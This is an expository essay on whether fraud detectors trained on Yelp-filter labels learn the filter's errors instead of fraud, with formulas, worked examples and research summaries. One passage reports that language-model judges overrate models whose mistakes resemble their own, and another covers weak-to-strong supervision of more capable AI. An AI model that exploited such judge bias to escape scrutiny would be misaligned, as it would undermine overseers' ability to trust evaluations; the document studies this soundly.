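# Do fraud detectors learn the platform's filter instead of fraud?

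## Fraud labels, filters and shortcuts

A fraud detector is a program that sorts reviews, payments or accounts into fraudulent and genuine ones. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases labelled as fraud or not fraud and finds patterns that predict the labels. They hold back some labelled cases as a test set and score the detector by how well its answers match their labels. Both training and testing depend on correct labels, but the labels often come from another automated system that was already running, such as a review site's filter or a bank's rules for blocking payments. A detector can then earn a high score by reproducing that system's decisions, including its mistakes.

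Yelp, an American site for reviews of local businesses, is the standard case. Its software sorts reviews into "Recommended" and "Not Recommended", and leaves the second group out of a business's star rating and shows it less prominently. Researchers download both groups, label the "Not Recommended" reviews fake and the others genuine, and train and test a detector on those labels. *Let Relations Speak* (Zuo, He and colleagues, 2026) used labels of this kind from YelpChi, a public collection of 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews, of which 14.53% count as fraud because Yelp filtered them. Its detector combines a large language model with a network that processes the links between reviews, such as a shared author. On the test set, the detector caught 83% of the fraud-labelled reviews. Its AUC, a measure of ranking, was 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

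Both figures measure agreement with Yelp's software. Whether the detector also finds fake reviews depends on how accurate the software's labels are, which can't be checked from the dataset.

The convention is old and still common. *NetSpam* (2017) describes such labels as "near ground-truth" (ground truth means labels that researchers accept as correct) and defends them as trustworthy though imperfect. *CRoC* (2025) equates "filtered" with spam and "recommended" with legitimate in one line of its appendix. For *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026), Kostin, Díaz García and Gutiérrez-Batista built a searchable store of 768,683 reviews with labels from Yelp's filter. A language model receives similar examples from this store before it judges a new review. The prompt describes these examples as coming from a "verified database", although only Yelp's filter had verified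 them.

### Why true labels are scarce

The true label of a review or payment is whether it was fraudulent. *Reviews in motion* (Amos, Maio and Mittal, 2022) points out that perhaps only a review's author knows this for certain. Careful reading is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people who tried to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance, and language models did no better.

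Payment fraud leaves more evidence, since people who lose money often complain. But if a bank blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraud, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If the payment goes through, the bank depends on the cardholder to notice the charge and report it, which may happen weeks later or never.

Fraud is also rare, so investigators who check cases at random have to review many to find one fraud. *FDB* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of public fraud datasets, includes a dataset of 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. An investigator who picked 1,000 of these payments at random could expect to find about two frauds. In some settings, according to the paper, the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

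Researchers mostly use labels that can't be fully verified. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on programs that detect lies in text, 120 of which concern fake reviews. Only 36 of the 289 used fully verifiable labels, and another 75 inferred the label from a proxy, such as a human rater's opinion. *Fraud Review Detection* (Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues, 2021) surveys 17 datasets, of which seven have labels from human judges, three have labels from a recommender system, and two have no labels. According to the survey, researchers apply supervised learning mostly to the Yelp data, so Yelp's filter has had an outsized influence on what "fake" means in this literature.

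The table lists the main sources of labels. Its last row includes a collection of 1,600 hotel reviews, which *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016) discusses. Half of the reviews are fakes that the collection's makers hired anonymous online workers to write.

| Source | What a "fraud" label records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform filter | The site's software hid the review | Yelp reviews in Zuo and colleagues |
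| User votes | Readers seldom voted the user's reviews helpful | Amazon reviewers in Zuo and colleagues: under 20% helpful votes means fraud, over 80% means genuine |
| Chargebacks and customer reports | The cardholder disputed the payment; a chargeback is the reversal that follows | Simulated card data in Zuo and colleagues, where 62% of transactions have no label |
| Alerts and investigations | A monitoring system flagged the transaction and, in some datasets, an investigator agreed | A bank's record of alerts and their outcomes |
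| Fakes written to order | A researcher asked someone to write a fake | The 1,600 hotel reviews |

Each source of labels has its own flaw. An honest but dull Amazon reviewer may get few helpful votes. A cardholder may dispute a purchase they made. Fakes written to order have the most reliable labels, because the researcher commissioned them, but *Modeling Review Spam* repeats an earlier finding that they do not resemble the fakes on real review sites. They also include no record of how a real fraudster's account behaves.

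### Filter labels, artefacts, shortcuts and leakage

A **filter label** is an existing automated system's decision that a researcher uses as if it were the true label. Suppose a satisfied customer writes "Great tacos, thanks" and Yelp hides the review. The filter label is "fake", although the true label is "genuine". Yelp does not claim that the review is fake, since its stated reasons for not recommending a review include how useful it is.

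A **labelling artefact** is a cue that predicts the filter label even among cases with the same true label. Review length is probably one. *Modeling Review Spam* notes that Yelp generally hides short or low-quality reviews, which need not be fake. If so, short honest reviews will be labelled "fake" more often than longer honest ones.

The phrase goes back to "annotation artifacts", from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They studied a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The hired workers who wrote the second sentences had habits, such as adding "no" or "nobody" to produce a contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence got 67% of one dataset right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common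 answer. In filter labels, such patterns come from software instead of workers.

A **shortcut** is a cue that a model relies on and that predicts the label in its dataset but not in the task people want the model for. For example, a detector uses a shortcut if it marks "Great tacos, thanks" as fake because the review is short. An artefact, by contrast, is a property of the data, whether or not a model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, treats whether the data contains a misleading cue and whether a model uses it as separate questions, because a trained model may use only some of the misleading cues in its data. Finding that length predicts Yelp's verdict therefore doesn't show that a particular detector uses length.

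*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave shortcut learning its name, bringing together older terms such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". In one of the paper's examples, a program recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. Another program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

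They also explain why ordinary testing misses this. Researchers normally split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so any accidental pattern appears in both. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but every training star sits in the top right or bottom left of the image. The network scores excellently on test images with the same layout. When the shapes move, its accuracy falls to chance because it had learned position instead of shape.

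The term is now used well beyond images. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training. The paper's models predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem. On ordinary test problems, the model given the most information had an R² of 0.85 (R² is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for). The researchers then stretched the problems' numerical values in a way that made no difference to either algorithm, and R² fell to 0.23. A model restricted to inputs that the stretching did not change scored 0.45 both times, so it looked worse on the ordinary problems but did better on the stretched ones.

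Shortcut learning still has no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three senses of a shortcut in current use: a cue that stops working when the data changes, a cue whose link to the label is not causal, and a cue that tiny deliberate changes can disrupt. A fraud detector that copies Yelp's filter fits the first sense, except that the labels have to change. New Yelp reviews will not reveal the copying, because the same filter labels them too. The detector's score falls when it is tested against labels from another source, even on the same reviews.

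**Label leakage** means that the inputs contain the label, or information that the labelling produced. For example, a table of payments might have a column for the investigator's case number, which stays empty unless the bank opens a case. A detector could do very well by checking whether the column is empty, but it would be useless on a new payment. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) documents a real example from water-quality monitoring. A threshold rule over eight columns produced the label "attack". All eight columns were also inputs, and a simple decision tree recovered the label from them with 99.5% accuracy.

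Developers often replace a category, such as the merchant's name, with the average label of its past cases. If they compute the average before setting the test cases aside, each test case's own label leaks into its input. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tried this with a category of random noise, and AUC still rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points across eight datasets. With only about two cases per category, the gain for one type of model was 5.9 points.

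The boundary between leakage and artefacts depends on how leakage is defined. Sharma follows an older definition by Kaufman and colleagues, in which leaked information is information about the target that would not legitimately be available at the moment of prediction. Under that definition, review length is not a leak, since anyone can count the words as soon as the review appears. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) defines leakage more broadly, as any feature that reveals the label through the way people collected the data rather than through behaviour, which would include many artefacts. The narrower definition is more useful here because leaks and artefacts need different remedies. A developer can delete a case-number column and lose nothing, whereas review length may carry some real information about fraud as well as about the filter.

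### Measures of performance

An experiment by Kostin and colleagues shows what the usual measures mean. They retrained their system on part of a set of hotel reviews and tested it on the rest. The percentages they report work out to 1,200 test reviews, 132 of them fake. The system flagged 125 reviews, 44 of them fake.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent: 44 of 125, or 35%.
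- *Recall* is the share of fraudulent cases that the detector flags: 44 of 132, or 33%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine cases that the detector flags by mistake: 81 of 1,068, or 7.6%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, was 86%, but a program that called every review genuine would have reached 89%. Loconte and colleagues estimate that where 90% of cases belong to one class, published deception detectors average 83.6% accuracy, which is also below the 90% they would get by always giving the more common answer.

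A low false positive rate can also mislead when fraud is rare. If a detector caught all 492 frauds in the European card data and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine payments, it would raise about 2,840 false alarms, and its precision would be 15%.

Precision, recall and the false positive rate all depend on a cutoff, the level of suspicion at which the detector flags a case. AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fraudulent case higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Two detectors can therefore rank cases almost equally well but perform differently once a cutoff is applied. In Zuo and colleagues' YelpChi results, their detector had an AUC of 0.921 and a recall of 83%, while an earlier detector, GTAN, had an AUC of 0.917 and a recall of 56%.

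All of these measures treat the labels as correct. When the labels are Yelp's decisions, recall is the share of hidden reviews that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of recommended reviews that it flags. Flagging an honest review that Yelp hid therefore counts as correct, and flagging a paid review that Yelp missed counts as a false alarm. An exact copy of Yelp's filter would have perfect precision and recall on this test, while a detector that recognised every fake review would score lower if the filter had made any mistakes.

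## How a detector comes to copy the filter that labelled its data

A detector can copy a filter without access to the filter's code. It only needs examples of what the filter flagged and inputs that help predict the flags. How much the detector also learns about fraud depends on where the filter makes mistakes, and a short formula makes this relationship precise.

### What a model learns from filter labels

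Let x stand for everything the detector knows about a review, such as its text and the age of the account. The formula has three ingredients:

- p(x) is the chance that a review with inputs x is fraudulent.
- r(x) is the filter's hit rate: the chance that it flags a fraudulent review with inputs x.
- q(x) is the filter's false positive rate: the chance that it flags a genuine review with inputs x.

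The filter can flag a review in two ways. Either the review is fraudulent and the filter catches it, which has probability r(x)p(x), or the review is genuine and the filter flags it by mistake, which has probability q(x)(1 − p(x)). The chance f(x) that the filter flags the review is the sum:

f(x) = r(x)p(x) + q(x)(1 − p(x))

A model trained on filter labels estimates f(x), not p(x). Suppose 100 reviews have identical inputs and the filter flagged 45 of them. Standard training penalties, such as the squared difference between score and label, are smallest when the model scores each of these reviews 0.45. The number of reviews that are actually fraudulent doesn't affect this score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores approach f(x) for every kind of review.

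*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the formula for any yes-or-no label that some process flips with a probability that depends on the case. In the paper's terms, the filter flips a fraudulent review's label with probability 1 − r(x) and a genuine review's with probability q(x).

### When the ranking by fraud risk survives

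Rearranging the formula separates the filter's behaviour from the fraud risk:

f(x) = q(x) + (r(x) − q(x))p(x)

Suppose first that r and q are constants, so the filter is equally good on every kind of review, and that r is larger than q. Then f(x) increases linearly with p(x), so the model ranks reviews exactly as it would if it had learned from true labels.

The scores are still wrong as probabilities of fraud, because they all lie between q, the share of genuine reviews the filter flags, and r, the share of fraud it catches. If q is 10% and r is 80%, a review with an even chance of being fraudulent scores 0.45. A developer who flags everything above 0.5 would miss some reviews that are more likely fraudulent than not. If the filter catches less than half of all fraud, no review reaches 0.5 and the detector flags nothing. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues show in *Learning with Noisy Labels*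 that moving the cutoff is enough to fix this. The right cutoff for flagging reviews that are more likely fraudulent than genuine is halfway between q and r.

Once r and q vary with x, a review can score highly because it is likely to be fraudulent or because the filter tends to flag reviews like it. The score doesn't separate these causes, so a review that is more likely to be fraudulent may rank below one that is less likely to be.

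### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 reviews, 2,000 come from new accounts and 8,000 from established ones. In both groups 10% are fraudulent, so account age does not predict fraud. But the filter flags a much larger share of the reviews from new accounts.

| | New accounts | Established accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent reviews | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
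| Fraudulent reviews that the filter flags | 180 (90%) | 240 (30%) | 420 (42%) |
| Genuine reviews that the filter flags | 720 (40%) | 144 (2%) | 864 (9.6%) |
| Share of reviews flagged, f(x) | 45% | 4.8% | 12.8% |

A detector could look only at account age and call new accounts suspicious. New accounts wrote 900 of the 1,284 flagged reviews (70.1%) but only 1,100 of the 8,716 unflagged ones (12.6%). For a score with two values, AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, so the detector's AUC against the filter labels is 0.79. Against the true labels, its AUC is 0.50, because new accounts wrote 20% of both the fraudulent and the genuine reviews. A developer who saw only the filter labels would conclude that account age was a strong sign of fraud.

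This happens because the first filter's mistakes are related to account age, not because of how many it makes. A second filter that flagged 42% of fraud and 9.6% of genuine reviews in both groups would make as many mistakes, but account age would score 0.50 against its labels because its mistakes would be unrelated to account age.

Adding better inputs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the detector also takes the review's text as input, and the text is enough to determine with certainty whether the review is fraudulent. The first filter's hit rate and false positive rate still depend only on account age, so the formula gives a fraudulent review from an established account a score of 0.30 and a genuine review from a new account a score of 0.40. Every review by a new account therefore outranks every review by an established one, even though the text contains enough information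 to rank them correctly.

### Why a held-out test set rewards the copying

Because the same filter labelled the test reviews, a model that has learned its harshness towards new accounts predicts the test labels better. Three detectors for the reviews in the example show how large the effect can be:

| Detector | AUC against the filter | AUC against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Uses account age only | 0.79 | 0.50 |
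| Recognises every fraudulent review | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Has both kinds of information and learns f(x) exactly | 0.87 | 0.84 |

On the filter's test set, the useless detector scores much higher than the perfect one. The third detector scores highest; it is good at finding fraud but loses some of that ability by matching the filter. Using a larger test set or repeating the experiment with different random splits would only confirm this order more precisely. Any choice the developer makes by comparing scores on filter labels, such as which inputs to keep, also favors matching the filter over finding fraud.

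If r and q were constant, the test would compare detectors fairly. Scores would be lower than against true labels, but maximising AUC on the filter labels would be equivalent to maximising it on the true ones, as Menon and colleagues note from earlier work.

Language models that grade other language models show a similar bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. The study found a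 correlation but didn't establish its cause. The cause is clearer in a fraud test set, because the judge is the same filter that supplied the training labels.

### Why a cue the filter uses need not be an artefact

An input that the filter uses is a labelling artefact only if it predicts the filter label among cases with the same true label. In the formula, this means that r(x) or q(x) changes with the input. For example, a filter could set a separate cutoff for each of two account-age groups, chosen so that it catches the same share of fraud and flags the same share of genuine reviews in both. Account age would then not be an artefact in the filter's labels, even though the filter uses it.

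A feature can also predict the first filter's flags even if the filter never checks it. For example, if new accounts seldom have a profile photo, a missing photo will predict which genuine reviews the filter flags.

A cue can also be both an artefact and real evidence of fraud. If 30% of new accounts' reviews in the example were fraudulent instead of 10%, and the filter's hit rates and false positive rates stayed the same, account age would score 0.82 against the filter and 0.63 against fraud. The detector would rely too heavily on account age if the developer kept it, but removing it would discard useful evidence.

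Filter labels alone aren't enough to tell whether a detector relies too heavily on account age. In the original example, the filter flags 45% of new accounts' reviews, and 10% of those accounts' reviews are fraudulent. It would also flag 45% if half of their reviews were fraudulent and it caught 90% of those without flagging any genuine ones. Account age would be a useless cue in the first case and an excellent one in the second, but the filter would flag the same share of new accounts' reviews in both.

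### How a detector can beat its labeller

A detector can be much better than the filter it learned from. The third detector in the table scores 0.84 against fraud, whereas the filter's own verdicts, treated as a score, reach only 0.66. Within each account-age group, the filter misses some frauds and flags some honest reviews for no reason that can be found in the inputs. The detector averages out these errors that look random, so it ranks every fraud above every genuine review from the same group. It still copies the filter's errors that follow account age.

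The optimistic case for filter labels depends on labelling errors averaging out. Natarajan and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which labels are flipped at random, at a constant rate for each class. On a standard two-dimensional test problem, their method matched the true labels 90.8% of the time when trained on clean labels and 88.5% of the time when 40% of the training labels were flipped. But the errors average out only with enough data. On a heart dataset with 270 cases, the accuracy of one of their methods fell from 83% with 20% of the labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped, barely better than always giving the more common answer.

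Their proofs assume that label flips don't depend on the inputs, and they leave other kinds of noise to later work. A rule-based filter rarely meets this assumption because it tends to make the same mistake on similar reviews.

Menon and colleagues find that some of the favourable results still hold when the noise depends on the inputs. Suppose that, for any given inputs, the filter is as likely to miss a fraud as to flag a genuine review, and that this error rate is always below one half, though it may differ between kinds of review. Then f(x) is above 0.5 exactly when p(x) is above 0.5, so the best yes-or-no detector is the same for filter labels as for true labels. A detector that is close to the best on filter labels is also fairly close on true labels. If the worst error rate is 40%, a detector whose accuracy is one percentage point below the best on filter labels is at most five points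 below the best on true labels.

This result is of limited use for fraud detection because it holds only for a cutoff of one half. Fraud is rare, so a useful detector often has to flag cases whose risk is far below 50%. To flag everything with a risk above 10%, the developer would need a cutoff of 0.14 if the filter's error rate is 5%, and 0.34 if it is 30%. The developer has to know the error rate to set the right cutoff. The filter in the worked example also doesn't meet the result's conditions, since it misses 70% of the fraud from established accounts and flags only 2% of their genuine reviews.

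Menon and colleagues' result for rankings requires different conditions. The filter must always be more likely to flag a fraudulent review than a genuine one with the same inputs. Its errors must depend only on a review's fraud risk and be most common where fraudulent and genuine reviews are hardest to tell apart. As risk rises, the miss rate must not grow relative to the false positive rate. Under these conditions, ranking by f(x) matches ranking by fraud risk, and a detector that maximises AUC on the noisy labels also maximises it on the true labels.

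They suggest that human labellers realistically produce this kind of noise, because they make mistakes on hard cases. To test its effect, they trained models to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping labels mostly for digits near the boundary. Their preferred algorithm was right on 96% of correctly labelled test images when 30% of the labels were flipped, and on 81% when 45% were flipped. A filter that mislabels only borderline reviews would do similarly little harm, but one that is biased against new accounts violates the conditions, because its errors depend on account age instead of how hard a review is to classify.

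### Labels from a separate source of evidence

A developer may be able to make a filter's errors look random by choosing the detector's inputs. The idea comes from co-training, which *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) proposed for problems with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Each example has two "views", and a model could learn from either one alone if it had enough labelled data. For a web page, one view is the words on the page and the other is the words in links that point to it. A model trained on one view can label examples for a model that uses only the other.

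This works best when the views are independent once the true label is known. For reviews, the filter might use only account data and the detector only the text. If the text of genuine reviews is unrelated to their account data, the filter's false positive rate is the same for every genuine text. If this also holds for fraudulent reviews, the share of fraud it catches doesn't vary with the text either. In the worked example, the filter would catch 42% of fraud and flag 9.6% of genuine reviews, whatever the text. A text-only detector trained on its labels would then rank reviews by fraud risk, even though the same labels misled the other detectors.

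In real data, the views are seldom this independent. If newcomers write shorter reviews, length correlates with account age, and the text-only detector can learn part of the filter's bias from it. Independence is also hard to check without true labels, because it has to hold separately among genuine reviews and among fraudulent ones. Still, the argument is a reason to prefer detectors whose inputs are largely unrelated to the filter's, and it suggests that the common practice of giving a detector every available behavioural feature is risky.

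### Experiments with students and weaker teachers

Researchers have directly tested how far a language model repeats its labeller's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, stood in for the people, and a larger model, the student, stood in for the more capable AI. They trained the teacher on true labels, then trained the student on the teacher's labels for new examples. They also trained a second copy of the large model on true labels to set a ceiling for the student's performance.

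The students almost always outperformed their teachers. Across 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer.

The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they copied some of the teachers' errors. When students were much larger than their teachers, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they began to fit the teachers' mistakes. On the language tasks, using true labels to choose when to stop training closed 10 percentage points more of the gap than using the teacher's labels. A fraud team that has only the filter's labels has to use those to choose when to stop.

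Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to imitate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that a large model has already learned much about the task from its earlier training, and that a small model's mistakes are hard for it to reproduce.

Goel and colleagues repeated the set-up in 2025 with newer, openly available models, pairing four teachers with three students on 15 tasks. The students started at 75.1% accuracy and the teachers at 79.2%. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, while training on true labels raised it to 86.3%. The researchers then looked at the test cases that the teacher got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on true labels. On these, the students trained on the teachers' labels were right 71.9% of the time. The tasks had two possible answers, so the students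 repeated the teacher's error in the other 28.1%.

Students gained most on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the teacher's before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. This fits the co-training argument that a labeller with different weaknesses from the student's is a better source of labels.

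### Which errors a student copies

A small language model is a poor stand-in for a fraud filter, which may work from simple counts such as the number of reviews per account. Burns and colleagues also ran experiments that come closer. In one, the teacher used only some of the student's inputs, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When they replaced the teacher's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

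They also built sets of wrong labels that followed a simple rule, such as flipping the labels of the longest examples. Students learned these errors much faster than they learned those of an ordinary small model. This is the most worrying result for review data, because a filter that tends to hide short reviews would produce similar errors.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included the teacher's answer. The students closed 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the answer. Including the answer amounts to label leakage, and it removed nearly all the benefit of using a stronger model.

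The amount of data also affects whether a student copies its teacher. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited examples should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, as the formula for f(x) also implies when the inputs determine the teacher's answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for why real students don't: they have more capacity than the teacher, their training discourages them more strongly from fitting every detail, or it stops early. The paper then shows that a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages if it has too few examples to reconstruct the teacher. Similarly, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from its own theory that students should avoid excessive training on a weak teacher's labels. Filter labels are plentiful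 and easy to obtain, so a fraud detector may have enough of them to reconstruct the filter without researchers noticing.

A more accurate filter does not always train a better detector. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified student model that can learn only some of its teachers' errors. The errors it can't learn do no harm, so the best teacher for one student may not be the best for another. By the same reasoning, a filter that makes many scattered mistakes could train a better fraud detector than one that makes fewer mistakes, all on new accounts.

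A student can improve on a teacher that relies on a shortcut. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, trained teachers on images in which a misleading cue usually matched the right answer, such as water behind water birds. The teachers labelled new images for stronger students. When the new images contained the same small share of exceptions to this pattern as the teacher's own training data, the students beat their teachers on average in all four datasets.

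Surprisingly, the advantage shrank when the researchers gave the students more exceptions to learn from. In their mathematical model, a large enough mismatch between the two shares can eliminate the advantage even with unlimited examples. A likely reason is that the teacher is least reliable on the exceptions, so a dataset with more of them contains more wrong labels. A fraud team could run into the same problem if its data had few reviews from new accounts and it collected more, but used the old filter to label them.

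## What detectors learn from Yelp's filtered reviews

Yelp is a good place to look for this copying in real data because it still shows the reviews it filters. In the founding study, *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues tested how well existing fake-review detectors worked on a commercial site. They used the same experiments to guess how Yelp's secret algorithm filtered reviews, which limits what the results can show about fake reviews.

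### Predicting the filter from words

The data covered 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area, some popular and some not.

| | Filtered | Not filtered | Share filtered | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 802 | 4,876 | 14.1% | 5,124 |
| Restaurants | 8,368 | 50,149 | 14.3% | 35,593 |

The researchers called the filtered reviews fake and the rest non-fake. (Yelp's verdicts aren't permanent: a 2020 recrawl of the same businesses found that some reviews had changed groups.)

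Their detector was a linear support vector machine, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weights for a review and compares the total with a cutoff. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the reviews into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. With the natural mix of about 14% filtered reviews, the detector had an F1 score of about 32 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. For the main experiments, they randomly discarded most of the unfiltered reviews to make the two classes equal, so a random guess would be right half the time.

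On the balanced data, detectors using single words were 65.6% accurate for hotels and 66.9% for restaurants. Adding word pairs raised the restaurant figure to 67.8% and lowered the hotel figure to 64.4%. The researchers also tried parts of speech, sentence structure and psychological categories of words, but no combination exceeded 68.1%.

### Fakes written by Mechanical Turk workers

These results were surprisingly poor, because word pairs had worked far better on fakes written to order. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues hired 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person imagined they worked in a hotel's marketing department and wrote one glowing review for a dollar. The researchers compared these fakes, which covered 20 popular Chicago hotels, with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews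 of the same hotels. A detector using word pairs told the two groups apart with 89.6% accuracy.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 88.8% accuracy. They then assembled the closest match they could from Yelp, using only four- and five-star reviews of popular Chicago hotels, and got at most 67.6%.

They considered two explanations. Yelp's labels might be very noisy, or the Yelp fakes might be a different kind of writing from the Turk fakes. To find out, they compared how often each word appears in fake and non-fake reviews. If F(w) and N(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two groups, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

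KL(F‖N) = Σ F(w) log₂(F(w) / N(w))

with the sum taken over all words. It is large when some words that are common in fakes are rare in other reviews. KL(N‖F) is large in the opposite case. A symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for groups with no words in common.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.27 for the Turk data, 0.12 for Yelp hotels and 0.10 for Yelp restaurants, so vocabulary separates the Yelp groups much less well. The KL divergence for the Turk data was nearly equal in the two directions, at 1.01 and 1.10. For Yelp hotels it was 2.23 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, and 200 words accounted for 75% of that difference. Words such as "us", "price", "feel" and "nice" were unusually common in filtered hotel reviews.

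The researchers concluded that the Turk workers had faked carelessly, while Yelp's spammers imitated honest customers but overused a few words. But filtered and unfiltered reviews would also sound alike if the labels were noisy and many filtered reviews were honest. The comparison explains the low accuracy on Yelp, but it doesn't rule out either of the original explanations.

The same problem affects their next experiment, in which they trained detectors on the Turk fakes and tested them on Yelp reviews. Accuracy was between 52.7% and 54.9%, and the detectors flagged only about a third of the filtered reviews. It made little difference whether the genuine training examples came from TripAdvisor or Yelp, or whether the test covered the original 20 hotels or others. The researchers inferred that Turk fakes don't represent the fakes on commercial sites. That follows only if the reviews Yelp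 filtered were mostly fake, because even a detector that recognised every fake would do badly on this test if most of them were honest.

The 89% figure is doubtful too. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests language models on deception, points out that all the fakes in this collection came from Mechanical Turk and all the genuine reviews from a website. A detector can therefore score well by learning where a review came from. To avoid this, the researchers added a dataset in which smartphone owners, all recruited through the same survey platform, wrote both the truthful and the deceptive reviews.

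### Five behavioural features

Because the words in reviews worked poorly as features, Mukherjee and colleagues defined five behavioural ones. They used these to compare reviewers who had written at least one filtered review, whom they called spammers, with all other reviewers.

| Feature | Definition | Authors of filtered reviews | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of reviews | The most reviews the author posted in one day | 75% posted six or more | 90% posted three or fewer |
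| Positive reviews | The share of the author's reviews that give four or five stars | For 85%, the share was above 80% | Shares varied widely |
| Review length | The author's average number of words per review | Most averaged 135 words or fewer | 92% averaged more than 200 |
| Reviewer deviation | The average gap between the author's star rating and other reviews of the same business | For 80%, the gap was at least 2.5 stars | For most, it was at most 0.6 stars |
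| Maximum content similarity | The similarity of the author's two most alike reviews, from 0 to 1 | 70% scored above 0.3 | 70% scored 0.18 or less |

Each review received its author's five values as inputs. On balanced data, these values alone gave much better results than any set of words.

| Inputs | Accuracy, hotels | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Five behavioural features | 83.2% | 82.8% |
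| Both | 84.8% | 86.1% |

The researchers then removed one behavioural feature at a time from the combined detector. Removing review length lowered performance the most, by 5.1 percentage points for hotels and 4.3 for restaurants. Removing reviewer deviation lowered it by less than a point for both. This makes it harder to believe that the detector had learned about fraud, because a dishonest rating is close to the purpose of a fake review, whereas many honest people write short reviews.

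The 86.1% figure also depends on the balanced classes. With the same detection and false-positive rates on the natural mix of reviews, slightly under half of the reviews the detector flagged would be ones Yelp had filtered.

### The case for trusting Yelp's labels

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the vast majority of the Yelp filter's labels are trustworthy, though they don't claim the filter is perfect. They base this on several kinds of evidence that seem to support the same conclusion.

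Filtered reviews differ in language from other reviews. A detector using only words told them apart about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The words overused in filtered reviews also fit earlier psychological research, which the researchers read as linking lies to personal pronouns and positive emotion. Reviewers' behaviour differs even more, in ways that make sense for fraud. Someone paid to promote businesses has reasons to post many reviews in a day, reuse old text and praise places that other customers dislike, while an honest customer seldom does all this. For each of the five behavioural features, Fisher's exact test rejected the hypothesis that reviewers with filtered and unfiltered reviews were equally likely to behave suspiciously (p < 0.01).

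Yelp's own conduct is also some evidence that the filter works. Yelp had run it since 2005 and was confident enough to let the public read the reviews it filtered out. The researchers argue that Yelp would not have kept an ineffective filter for so long, and they cite a *BusinessWeek* article that described the filter as highly accurate. They consider some false positives inevitable on a site of Yelp's size.

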